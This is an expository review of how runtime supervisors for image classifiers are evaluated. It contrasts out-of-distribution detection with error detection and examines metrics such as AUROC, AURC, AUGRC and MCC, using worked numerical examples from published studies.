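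2. "In distribution" has no sharp boundary. A CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 93.7% of the original test images, 80.4% after brightening by a factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at 4. No step in this series is the obvious point at which the images become OOD.
3. Even with a sharp boundary, a perfect OOD detector would differ from a perfect error detector. It would reject unfamiliar images that the network gets right and accept familiar ones that it gets wrong.
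4. Errors can be labelled. An evaluator only has to run the network on a labelled test set and compare its outputs with the labels.
5. When the real task is this easy to measure, there is no reason to measure a stand-in, so supervisors should be scored on errors.

The conclusion is about how to evaluate supervisors. Most of those built for OOD detection can, without modification, be scored on how well they detect errors. Guérin and colleagues also want to keep OOD images in the test data, although studies of error detection had rarely included them.

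### What a perfect OOD detector lets through

To test the third premise, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number collection SVHN) with nine OOD sets: three of novel classes, three of altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three of adversarial attacks. They used two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, with each of the 27 pairings, which gave 54 scenarios.

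The OOD images were known, so the study could simulate a perfect detector that rejected all of them and accepted everything else. It measured the detector's recall and precision on the network's errors. For novel classes, precision was 100%, since the network could not output the correct class. Median recall over the 18 novelty scenarios was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the detector accepted more than 7% of the errors. On altered images and attacks, recall was lower, and many of the outputs the detector rejected were correct.

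Recall depends as much on the mix of test images as on novelty detection. A classifier with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the test adds 10,000 novel images, a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If the test adds only 1,000, the same detector catches 1,000 of 1,630, or 61%. In both tests 6.3% of the accepted outputs are wrong, because the detector accepts every familiar image, including those the classifier gets wrong. Novel objects are probably much rarer on a road than in these test sets, so recall there could be well below 0.93.

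If the test adds 10,000 images brightened by a factor of 3 and the classifier gets 55.2% of them right, a perfect OOD detector rejects 4,480 errors and 5,520 correct outputs, so more than half of its rejections are false alarms.

A stand-in could still be useful if it ranked supervisors in the right order. Guérin and colleagues compared six: Mahalanobis distance, the boxes of Outside-the-Box, softmax confidence, energy, and the last two again with ReAct, a method that caps unusually large neuron values before computing the score. They tested statistically whether one supervisor in each pair did better across the 54 scenarios, first at detecting OOD images and then at detecting errors. The two sets of comparisons did not match. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall of errors, but not of OOD images. High recall alone does not make it the best supervisor, because rejecting more outputs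 raises recall. It also had no adjustable threshold, while the other five used whichever threshold gave the best balance of precision and recall, which an engineer could not know in advance.

Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for such mismatches, based on nine detectors and 13 network architectures. In an OOD test, the detector is supposed to accept familiar images, even misclassified ones. Softmax confidence tends to be low on misclassified images, so a detector that uses it rejects many of them and scores worse. Newer detectors improved their results on earlier benchmarks by accepting more of these errors rather than by finding more OOD images, a change that a safety engineer would consider worse performance. Yang and colleagues also note that all the studies that scored detectors on errors found that no modern detector beat softmax confidence.

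The error target also affects how engineers should build a supervisor. The ResNet that Guérin and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. These images were often outliers in feature space, so including them stretched the boxes that Outside-the-Box fits around the training features. Fitting a simple version of the supervisor only on correctly classified images raised its average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, a small gain but consistent across scenarios. Precision fell slightly according to the statistical test, but still rounded to 0.68. The original box and activation-pattern supervisors already excluded misclassified images, based on their designers' intuition.

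### Lucky answers and harmless errors

Few researchers, including those who work on OOD detection, dispute that a safety supervisor should stop errors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) describes the aim of OOD detection as filtering out inputs for which a model cannot make proper predictions. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) redefines the task as detecting inputs that the deployed model cannot predict correctly. It is less clear that a supervisor should accept every correct output.

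Suppose someone leaves the lens cap on, and a cat-or-dog classifier answers "dog" to every black image. If half the animals in front of the camera are dogs, half its answers are correct. A supervisor should reject all the black images, but a score based on the classifier's errors counts a rejection as a false alarm whenever the animal was a dog.

Dario and colleagues accept that a network may be right on inputs outside the ODD, but they define these inputs as outside its model scope because the network should never have received them. Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" in a different sense, which also excludes answers that are right by luck. In their landing system, an image is in scope only if the network has found the features that its output relies on. An output can therefore be correct but out of scope, or wrong but in scope if the network found all the features, so this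 definition is not directly tied to errors.

Guérin and colleagues mention but do not adopt another definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a limit chosen by the user. They object that this definition describes a set and cannot classify a single image. But using a set helps with lucky answers, because 50% accuracy on a thousand black images can show whether the network is reliable on such images, while one correct answer cannot.

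Errors also differ in the harm they do. For the braking system above, mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle may kill someone, while the reverse mistake causes an unnecessary stop. A plain error count gives both the same weight. Some outputs that count as errors are safe to act on. SMIRK's badly placed box, for example, would still have made the car brake for a real pedestrian. Ferreira and colleagues recommend using hazard analysis to identify which errors matter. One such method lists the confusions a classifier can make and rates the severity of the action each would trigger. In 2024 they knew of no one who had applied this to supervisor design.

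Hazard is therefore the better criterion for rejecting outputs in a particular vehicle or aircraft, but it requires knowledge of the whole system. A supplier who sells one detector to several manufacturers can measure the detector's errors but not how each manufacturer's brakes will respond to them. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues accept error detection as a good general formulation.

### How much the missing boundary matters

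Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the problem of drawing this boundary to the paradox of the heap, which asks how many grains of sand can be removed before a heap is no longer a heap. Some benchmarks treat an "African bush elephant" as new to a network trained on the class "African elephant". Long and colleagues instead measured how far each test image was from the training images in content and in style, and divided the images into 64 groups. Most detectors did far better on groups with very unfamiliar content than on groups close to the training classes. An evaluator can therefore make a detector look good by choosing test images whose content is far from the training classes.

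Defenders of OOD detection can reply that the boundary should depend on the application. For most tasks, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this means that OOD images share no labels with the training data. This rule settles the case of the frog and the cat-or-dog classifier, but it is laborious to apply to a large collection. Yang and colleagues assembled 31,807 images from 637 classes of the full ImageNet collection, excluding the 1,000 classes their classifiers were trained on. They removed classes that contained one of those 1,000 or belonged to one, such as frozen dessert, which includes ice cream. They then spent 26 hours selecting classes and images by hand, partly to avoid pairs that look alike, such as violas and violins. Even then, some cases remain unclear. A network trained to tell dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals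 from vehicles, in which case a cat would not be a new class.

Labelling faults can also distort results directly. In one example in *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), a study of OOD object detection, the method correctly recognised a bottle, one of its known classes. The test protocol counted this as a mistake because the photograph came from a set assumed to contain no known objects.

What counts as an error can also be unclear, especially outside classification. A detector's box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, is large enough. Most applications require an overlap of 0.5, but Dario and colleagues require 0.7 because landing needs precision. A box with an overlap of 0.6 is therefore an error by their rule but correct by the usual one. Guérin and colleagues overstate the case when they call the model scope unambiguous.

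Still, the overlap boundary is less arbitrary than the brightness boundary, because engineers can derive the required overlap from how accurately the aircraft has to know its position. The natural way to set a limit on brightness is to look at how often the network fails, which makes the limit depend on the error target again.

### Errors without labels

The premise that errors can be labelled holds for stored test sets. Each image has a correct label that doesn't depend on the network, so after retraining, an evaluator only has to run the network again to find its errors. Dario and colleagues still call the model scope "purely theoretical", because knowing it fully would require the correct answer for every possible input. This limits what a test-set score can show, though it does not refute an argument about scoring on test sets.

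In operation, images arrive without correct answers. An airline could use instrument readings to log how often its aircraft left the permitted approach, but someone would have to label the images afterwards to count the runway detector's errors. Labelled examples are likely to be scarcest for the rare conditions in which a supervisor matters most. A score based on errors covers only the conditions in the test set, which is why Ferreira and colleagues, who favour the error target, insist that tests include every threat found in the safety analysis.

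### One supervisor or several

A designer who wants to catch both unfamiliar inputs and errors on familiar ones has to decide whether one supervisor should do both. *TrustLoRA* (2025) treats the task as a single decision that rejects both misclassified images of known classes and images of unknown classes. According to the paper, altered images make this harder because a known object in bad conditions starts to resemble an unknown one.

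Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, compute separate scores for whether the input is familiar and whether the prediction is right, and accept an output only if both scores pass their thresholds. They count every accepted OOD image as a failure. The OOD images in their experiments belong to new classes, which the network cannot classify correctly, so the same outputs should be rejected under Guérin and colleagues' definition. The two teams would disagree only about altered images that the network still classifies correctly.

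Adding a second score to softmax confidence brought a modest benefit. Li, Sha and colleagues measured how well the scores accepted a CIFAR-100 classifier's correct outputs, using F1, which combines precision and recall into a single number up to 100. When the test included new classes similar to the known ones, the most helpful second score raised F1 from 67.42 to 67.67. When it included very different images, F1 rose from 57.03 to 59.16. These results use the best thresholds for the test data, so adding a score could not make them worse. In a fairer trial, the team chose the thresholds on one set of outliers and tested them on another, and the second score raised F1 from 24.4 to 26.0.

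Dario and colleagues go further and divide the work among three supervisors. Three of the paper's five authors, including Guérin, also wrote the 2022 argument, so it is partly a revision by the same team. Each supervisor gets its own kind of threat:

| Supervisor | What it should catch | What it reads | In the landing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Inputs from conditions outside the specification | Other sensors, sometimes the image | Compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach |
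| OOD | Inputs inside the ODD but unlike the training data | The input only | Checks brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges against their ranges in training |
| OMS | Errors that remain, including those on familiar inputs | The network's inner values or outputs | Draws boxes around the raw scores of correct detections |

Rules on position and attitude are simple enough for engineers to verify and certify, which is difficult for a supervisor based on neuron values. The classification also recategorizes many well-known methods. For example, Mahalanobis distance and energy come from research on OOD detection, but Dario and colleagues count them as OMS supervisors because they use the network's features or outputs. An alarm from such a score could mean either that the input is strange or that the network has made an error on an ordinary one.

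Li, Lu and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. They consider it legitimate to ask whether an input comes from a different distribution, but argue that a classifier's features and outputs cannot be used to answer that question. They also found that models of the images themselves can fail badly, so reading only the input does not solve the problem. The four image properties in the landing system can reveal glare or blur, but would probably not reveal a truck on a well-lit runway. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that new content is harder to detect than a change in image quality.

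Li, Lu and colleagues add that designers should first decide whether they want a network to flag unfamiliar conditions or cope with them. A hospital that buys a new scanner would usually prefer a classifier that still works on the new images to one that rejects them all. The two aims can conflict. When the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a set of outliers, its accuracy on altered images of the known classes fell by more than 10%.

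Supervisors with different jobs can be scored in the same way. Dario and colleagues evaluate all three supervisors by the errors they remove and the correct outputs they reject, much as the 2022 argument recommends, and each type caught some errors that the others missed. But this scoring conflicts with their definition of model scope. If the network correctly finds a runway from outside the permitted approach and the ODD supervisor rejects the image, their formula counts the rejection as a false alarm, although by their definition the network should never have received the image. An evaluator who follows that definition would have to leave such images out of the false-alarm count or report them separately.

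## Measuring how well scores separate good outputs from bad

A table of counts describes a supervisor at one threshold. Two supervisors' tables may differ only because one supervisor has a stricter threshold, even if their anomaly scores rank the inputs equally well. To compare the scores, researchers mostly use measures that cover all thresholds. The 2019 framework of Henriksson and colleagues combines these with measures at particular thresholds, and later studies have shown what several of these measures leave out.

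### The 2019 framework

Each of the framework's six test cases pairs inliers with outliers. A developer trains the supervised network on some of the inliers and tests the supervisor on the rest, mixed with the outliers. The developer must not use the outliers to build the supervisor.

| Inliers | Outliers | Training images | Inliers in the test | Outliers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Omniglot, handwritten characters from over 50 alphabets | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
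| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, small photographs in 200 classes | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Simulated sunny motorway | The same motorway in fog | 7,629 | 788 | 787 |
| Simulated sunny motorway | City streets | 7,629 | 788 | 488 |
| Real driving, dry and by day | Night | 120,000 | 127,500 | 75,000 |
| Real driving, dry and by day | Rain | 120,000 | 127,500 | 60,000 |

Henriksson and colleagues published results for the CIFAR-10 case and the two simulated cases only.

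All supervisors in a test case must monitor the same trained network. A supervisor's score changes with the network if it is computed from the network's features or raw scores, so if two teams train their own networks, a better result could come from the network rather than the supervisor. Supervisors may use the inner layers as long as all have the same access.

The framework specifies four plots. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the precision-recall curve shows precision against recall. A pair of histograms shows the distributions of anomaly scores for inliers and outliers. The risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among accepted outputs at each level of coverage, and it is the only plot that reflects the network's own mistakes.

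Seven numbers summarize these plots, and all of them can be calculated for a made-up test with eight images. Four inliers have anomaly scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and four outliers have scores of 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The network misclassifies the inlier that scores 0.6, and every outlier counts as an error. With four inliers, "5% of inliers" means none and "95% of inliers" means all four.

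| Number | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Area under the ROC curve | 0.875 |
| AUPRC | Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.917 |
| TPR05 | Recall when the supervisor rejects 5% of inliers | 3 of 4, or 0.75 |
| P95 | Precision at 95% recall | 4 of 6, or 0.67 |
| FNR95 | Share of outliers accepted when the supervisor rejects 95% of inliers | 0 |
| CBPL (coverage breakpoint at performance level) | Highest acceptance coverage at which accuracy on accepted outputs matches the network's accuracy on inliers alone | 4 of 8, or 0.5 |
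| CBFAD (coverage breakpoint at full anomaly detection) | Highest acceptance coverage with no outlier accepted | 2 of 8, or 0.25 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier has a higher score than a randomly chosen inlier, with ties counting half. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines it this way. In the example, the outlier has the higher score in 14 of the 16 possible pairs. Unlike AUPRC, AUROC does not depend on how many outliers the test contains.

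Two supervisors with the same AUROC can behave very differently at the thresholds an engineer would consider using. TPR05 measures how many outliers a supervisor catches while raising few false alarms, and P95 reflects how many false alarms it raises when it catches nearly every outlier. FNR95 measures how many outliers look more familiar than almost all inliers, which no usable threshold would catch. CBPL is the only one of the seven metrics that depends on whether the network classifies the inliers correctly. CBFAD depends on the single lowest-scoring outlier. Without the outlier at 0.3, it would rise from 0.25 to 4 of 7, or 0.57.

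### The CIFAR-10 result

For the CIFAR-10 case, Henriksson and colleagues used softmax confidence to supervise VGG16, a 16-layer classifier with an accuracy of 91.9%. The right-hand column shows their results converted into counts.

| Number | Result | Among 10,000 inliers and 10,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.857 | The outlier has the higher score in 85.7% of pairs |
| AUPRC | 0.836 | Precision averages 83.6% over all levels of recall |
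| TPR05 | 0.284 | With 500 false alarms, the supervisor catches 2,840 outliers and misses 7,160 |
| P95 | 0.623 | To catch 9,500 outliers, it raises about 5,749 false alarms |
| FNR95 | 0.0022 | When it rejects 9,500 inliers, it still accepts 22 outliers |
| CBPL | 0.2264 | Accuracy returns to 91.9% when it accepts only 4,528 of the 20,000 outputs |
| CBFAD | 0 | It cannot accept any output without also accepting an outlier |

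An AUROC of 0.857 suggests a reasonably good detector, but judging by the other metrics, the supervisor would be hard to use. The number of false alarms can be calculated from P95. If 9,500 correct rejections make up 62.3% of all rejections, the supervisor rejects about 15,249 inputs in total. About 5,749 of these are inliers, which is 57% of all inliers.

A perfect supervisor would have a CBPL of 0.5, because it would accept all 10,000 inliers and regain the original accuracy at that coverage. This supervisor had to accept only 4,528 outputs to regain that accuracy, and about 4,161 of them were correct. The network had classified 9,190 inliers correctly, so the supervisor discarded 55% of the network's correct answers.

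The risk-coverage curve stayed above zero even at the lowest coverage, so the network was wrong on some of the images with the lowest anomaly scores. Henriksson and colleagues point out that AUROC alone would not have shown this. Part of the difficulty comes from the data, because Tiny ImageNet contains animals and vehicles that belong to CIFAR-10 classes, so some of the "outliers" are arguably not outliers.

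### When outliers are rare

Half of the images in the CIFAR-10 test are outliers, which would be an extraordinary proportion on a road, and precision drops as outliers become rarer. If r is the recall, f the false positive rate and p the share of outliers among the inputs, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The table applies the formula to the same softmax supervisor at two thresholds.

| Share of outliers | Precision when it catches 95% of outliers and rejects 57% of inliers | Precision when it catches 28.4% of outliers and rejects 5% of inliers |
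|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.3% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 15.5% | 38.7% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

A supervisor with an AUROC of 0.857 can reject about 61 inputs for each outlier it catches, if one input in a hundred is an outlier and the supervisor catches 95% of them. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on networks that process graphs, warns that AUROC can be too optimistic when outliers are rare and recommends the area under the precision-recall curve for such data.

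The recommendation helps only if the test data contain outliers at a realistic rate. The AUPRC of 0.836 comes from a balanced test and is just as optimistic. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* therefore reports AUPRC separately for each frequency of outliers. An evaluator may not know how often a vehicle will encounter outliers, but can use recall and the false positive rate to calculate precision for a range of plausible frequencies.

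### Perfect results that hide a difference

In the simulated driving cases, the supervisor was a variational autoencoder with no network to supervise, so CBPL did not apply. AUROC, AUPRC, TPR05 and P95 were all 1 and FNR95 was 0 for both fog and city streets. The city images were still the harder case, because the histograms showed that their scores were closer to those of the sunny motorway.

CBFAD was 0.5 for fog and 0.62 for city streets, which makes city streets, the harder case, look easier. A supervisor that separates inliers from outliers perfectly can accept every inlier and no outliers, so its CBFAD equals the share of inliers in the test set. That share was 788 of 1,575 images in the fog test and 788 of 1,276 in the city test, so the two scores differ only because the city test had fewer outliers.

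Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, examined this weakness in general. An AUROC of 1 means that at least one threshold separates the two groups without error. It does not reveal whether the usable thresholds span a wide range or a sliver that a slightly different set of images would close. They proposed another measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC):

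1. Put the anomaly scores on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Plot the false positive rate and the miss rate against the threshold.
3. Average the areas under the two curves. Lower is better, and a random detector gets 0.5.

The area under the first curve is the mean score of the inliers, and the area under the second is 1 minus the mean score of the outliers. AUTC is therefore (1 − g)/2, where g is the outlier mean minus the inlier mean. If inliers average 0.2 and outliers 0.8, g is 0.6 and AUTC is 0.2. AUTC depends only on the means, so it can improve even when more outliers overlap with inliers.

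This happened in their own experiment, which compared ODIN with SNGP. ODIN slightly changes the image and applies a high temperature before computing softmax confidence, while SNGP is a network whose last layer estimates its own uncertainty. Both classified CIFAR-10 images, and the outliers included Tiny ImageNet and house numbers. The table gives all values as percentages and counts misses at thresholds that accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

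| Outliers | Method | AUROC | AUTC | Outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | ODIN | 99.1 | 33.6 | 4.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SNGP | 97.4 | 26.4 | 14.1 |
| House numbers | ODIN | 89.9 | 40.4 | 50.9 |
| House numbers | SNGP | 99.1 | 18.3 | 5.0 |

On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC even though it missed more than three times as many outliers. Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC, and neither energy nor an autoencoder's error naturally ranges from 0 to 1. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and recommend also reporting results at a fixed threshold. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, has since used AUTC alongside AUROC. The histograms are still more informative for a safety engineer than either AUTC or AUROC.

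Many benchmarks choose a new threshold for each set of outliers, but a deployed supervisor uses one threshold for every input. In the ODIN rows, a single threshold missed 4.3% of one outlier set and half of the other. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold without using the outliers in the final test, then applying it to all outlier sets.

### One name for two measures

Studies often report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, alongside AUROC. Its meaning depends on which group counts as positive. *What Information Matters?* treats outliers as positives, so its FPR95 is the share of inliers rejected when the supervisor catches 95% of outliers. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats inliers as positives, so its FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when the supervisor accepts 95% of inliers.

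For the softmax supervisor in the CIFAR-10 case, the first definition gives 57%, from P95, and the second gives 72%, from TPR05. A reader who compared a 57% from one paper with a 72% from another could conclude that one supervisor was better when the two were the same. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues pointed out this conflict in 2023, and it persists in the two 2026 papers. Neither definition is the framework's FNR95, which fixes the share of inliers rejected at 95%.

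### How training the network changes its supervisor

The framework requires a fixed network, so it doesn't show how much the results depend on that network. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) trained VGG16 and a newer design, DenseNet, on CIFAR-10. They saved each network after every ten epochs (passes through the training data) and tested two supervisors on each saved version, with Tiny ImageNet as outliers. The supervisors were softmax confidence and OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class whose probability grows as an image's raw scores depart from those typical of its class.

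AUROC rose almost linearly with the network's accuracy. The table shows the best version of DenseNet from each of three training runs, with softmax confidence as the supervisor.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | FNR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.8% | 0.824 | 0.0015 |
| With randomly altered images | 93.1% | 0.848 | 0.0024 |
| With altered images and a changing learning rate | 94.6% | 0.875 | 0.0049 |

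The supervisor got better at ranking images overall, but the share of outliers it accepted at the strict threshold more than tripled, from 15 to 49 in 10,000. (The paper prints these small values under P95, but its P95 and FNR95 headings appear to be swapped, because precision at 95% recall can't be below 49% when half the images are outliers.) Henriksson and colleagues attribute the increase partly to overfitting, which makes the network overconfident on images it has never seen, and partly to the classes the two data sets share. They think a low FNR95 is probably more important than a high AUROC for safety-critical use.

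On the most accurate DenseNet, OpenMax had an AUROC of 0.860 but a TPR05 of 0, meaning it caught no outliers when false alarms were limited to 5%. One possible cause is that many images shared the top score, so a threshold could only accept or reject them together.

In a larger follow-up, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) tested three supervisors on four networks with three kinds of outlier. They found the straight-line relation again on Tiny ImageNet, but not on house numbers or random noise. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence, in percent, for the most accurate version of each network.

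| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 86.7 | 95.3 | 99.0 |
| VGG16 | 84.9 | 89.3 | 33.0 |
| WRN-28 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 97.7 |
| WRN-40 | 86.5 | 89.5 | 83.8 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the four networks had similar scores. On noise, VGG16 scored below 50%, which means its supervisor usually treated noise as more familiar than real photographs. ODIN and OpenMax did even worse on this network, at about 6%. According to the paper, noise activated VGG16 more strongly than the training images did.

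AUROC varied by as much as 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on house numbers between saved networks whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Bad tuning could explain the variation for ODIN and OpenMax, but not for softmax confidence, which has no settings to tune. The training results didn't indicate which network would be easiest to supervise. A result for one trained network therefore doesn't carry over to a retrained copy, even one with the same accuracy.

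The follow-ups also exposed a flaw in CBPL. Each network has to regain its own original accuracy, so a network with 95% accuracy needs a stricter threshold than one with 85% and gets a lower CBPL. The 2021 study added Cov10, the acceptance coverage at a fixed error rate of 10%, which rose with accuracy. The coverage figures in these studies need some caution. In the 2019 follow-up, a VGG16 with 86.11% accuracy has a CBPL of 0.504, which would require about 8,685 correct outputs on a balanced test of 20,000 images. The network produced only 8,611, so the calculation must differ from the framework's definition.

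### Three supervisors on 79 data sets

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested supervisors in a setting closer to deployment. Each supervisor had to accept or reject one image at a time, using a threshold chosen without outliers. The study used 79 data sets built from traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images, covering new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, changed conditions such as snow, and adversarial attacks. The supervisors were ALOOC (which rebuilds the image), Outside-the-Box, and ODIN.

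Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With TP for bad inputs rejected, TN for good ones accepted, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 for perfect decisions, −1 for decisions that are always wrong, and about 0 for random decisions, however high their accuracy. The supervisor in the opening table of counts, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, gets 0.68.

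Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the supervisors were "no more accurate than a random monitor". On new classes, MCC ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. Some results were much better but did not carry over to other conditions. For example, ALOOC reached 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. Across all data sets, the differences between the three supervisors were not statistically significant.

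The study also tested supervisors on familiar images, where they can only help by catching ordinary errors. Adding a supervisor reduced the traffic-sign classifier's MCC from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64. On CIFAR-10, MCC fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. AUROC doesn't reflect this loss because it leaves out both the threshold and the classifier.

The verdict applies to complete supervisors, including their thresholds, but not necessarily to their scores. In the test with German signs as inliers and Belgian signs as outliers, ODIN rejected practically every Belgian sign but also 99% of the German ones. Such a supervisor is useless, but its MCC of 0.03 could result from poor scores or a poor threshold, and the researchers had to choose ODIN's threshold themselves. An evaluation therefore needs to measure both how well the scores rank inputs and how well the supervisor performs at a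 fixed threshold. The test also used a small, old network with about 100,000 parameters, and the larger follow-up by Henriksson and colleagues suggests that results would differ on other networks.

### Judging the network and the supervisor together

By 2022, four research communities all said they wanted to catch a classifier's errors, but they ranked confidence scores with different measures. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argued for a single measure. The seemingly obvious candidate, an AUROC that treats the network's errors as the positives, is flawed when a supervisor changes the network. If a method makes the network worse and the added errors are easy to detect, this AUROC rises even though the system is no safer.

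The paper recommends the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it, an evaluator sorts the outputs from most to least trusted, accepts them one by one, records the error rate among the accepted outputs after each step, and averages these rates. In the eight-image example, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8, and their mean is 0.335. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected risk if someone picks the coverage at random. A lower AURC is better, and either a more accurate network or a better ranking can reduce it.

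ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout can rank differently under AUROC and AURC. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, and the paper that introduced it reported a higher AUROC for errors than Monte Carlo dropout had. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this result, but they found that training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate. On ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, dropout had the lower AURC (0.067 versus 0.073), so it left fewer undetected errors overall.

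Jaeger and colleagues tested confidence scores on six data sets with corrupted images, new subclasses and new classes. No published method beat softmax confidence, with or without dropout, across this range. A narrow test can mislead. For example, with a classifier trained on house numbers, Mahalanobis distance beat softmax confidence when the outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AURC of 0.049 compared with 0.053. But on familiar images from wildlife cameras, its AURC was 0.188, more than twice the 0.086 of softmax confidence.

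The study also found that rounding can make softmax confidence look worse at detecting errors than it is. Computers round probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1, so those outputs can no longer be ranked by confidence. For one highly accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC for detecting errors was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with the usual 32 bits and 69.3% with 16 bits. A new method may therefore beat a 32-bit baseline only because rounding lowered the baseline's score. Jaeger and colleagues recommend 64-bit numbers or temperature scaling before softmax.

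### How much a confident error should count

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far more weight to errors near the top of the ranking than to errors lower down. Once accepted, an error counts in every later average, and the early averages cover very few outputs. In a test of 1,000 images, an error in first place adds (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) / 1,000 to AURC, or about 0.0075, which is about 11 times as much as an error in place 500.

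Traub and colleagues replace the risk with a "generalized risk", the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all inputs, not just the accepted ones. The supervisor in the opening table of counts accepted 875 of 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, so its ordinary risk is 20/875, or 2.3%, and its generalized risk is 20/1,000, or 2.0%. Averaging the generalized risk over all levels of coverage gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which is 0.25 in the eight-image example. In the AUGRC, an error ranked first counts only twice as much as one ranked in the middle.

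If a is the network's accuracy and A is the AUROC for errors, then

AUGRC = (1 − A) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The first term falls as the ranking improves, and the second depends only on the network. For a network with 90% accuracy, a random score gives an AUGRC of 0.05 and a perfect one 0.005. With A = 0.9 the result is 0.014, so on average 1.4% of all inputs become accepted errors. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking while the other stays fixed always lowers AUGRC, but this is not guaranteed for AURC. In a CIFAR-10 test, the method with the worse accuracy and the worse ranking had the better AURC, because the other method had a few errors at the very top of its list. Most of these errors were on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

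The choice of measure affects which scores look best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six data sets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

Ordinary risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which matters to a patient whose diagnosis the supervisor has accepted. Generalized risk is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted, so multiplying it by the number of images in an hour of driving gives the number of undetected errors. Because generalized risk divides by all outputs rather than only the accepted ones, the area under its curve gives less weight to confident errors, even though no supervisor catches these. Generalized risk also falls when a supervisor accepts fewer outputs, so it needs to appear next to the coverage. Both areas average over thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that accepts 1% of images. Traub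 and colleagues suggest restricting the area to the relevant range when evaluating a particular application.

The risk-coverage curve may be more useful to safety engineers than the area under it, because a safety requirement can refer to a point on the curve. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) uses the trade-off between risk and coverage to link a network's performance to the safety requirements for a car. For networks that label every pixel or draw boxes, the thesis treats each pixel or box as a separate output to accept or reject. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules, similarly reports how much coverage remains at a chosen maximum risk. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines risk with a general loss function, so a missed pedestrian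 could count more than a misread sign.

Areas under a curve from different studies are comparable only if they were calculated the same way. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trained five versions of a classifier on different parts of the data. It warns that the AURC of their pooled predictions can differ noticeably from the average of their separate AURCs, because each version has its own confidence scale.

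### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The criticism has changed the standard measures only slightly. According to *STOOD-X methodology* (2025), AUROC is the standard measure on the public leaderboard of OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, also uses AUROC as its main measure. It adds the area under two precision-recall curves, one with inliers as the positive class and one with outliers, and replaces accuracy with F1 because the groups differ in size.

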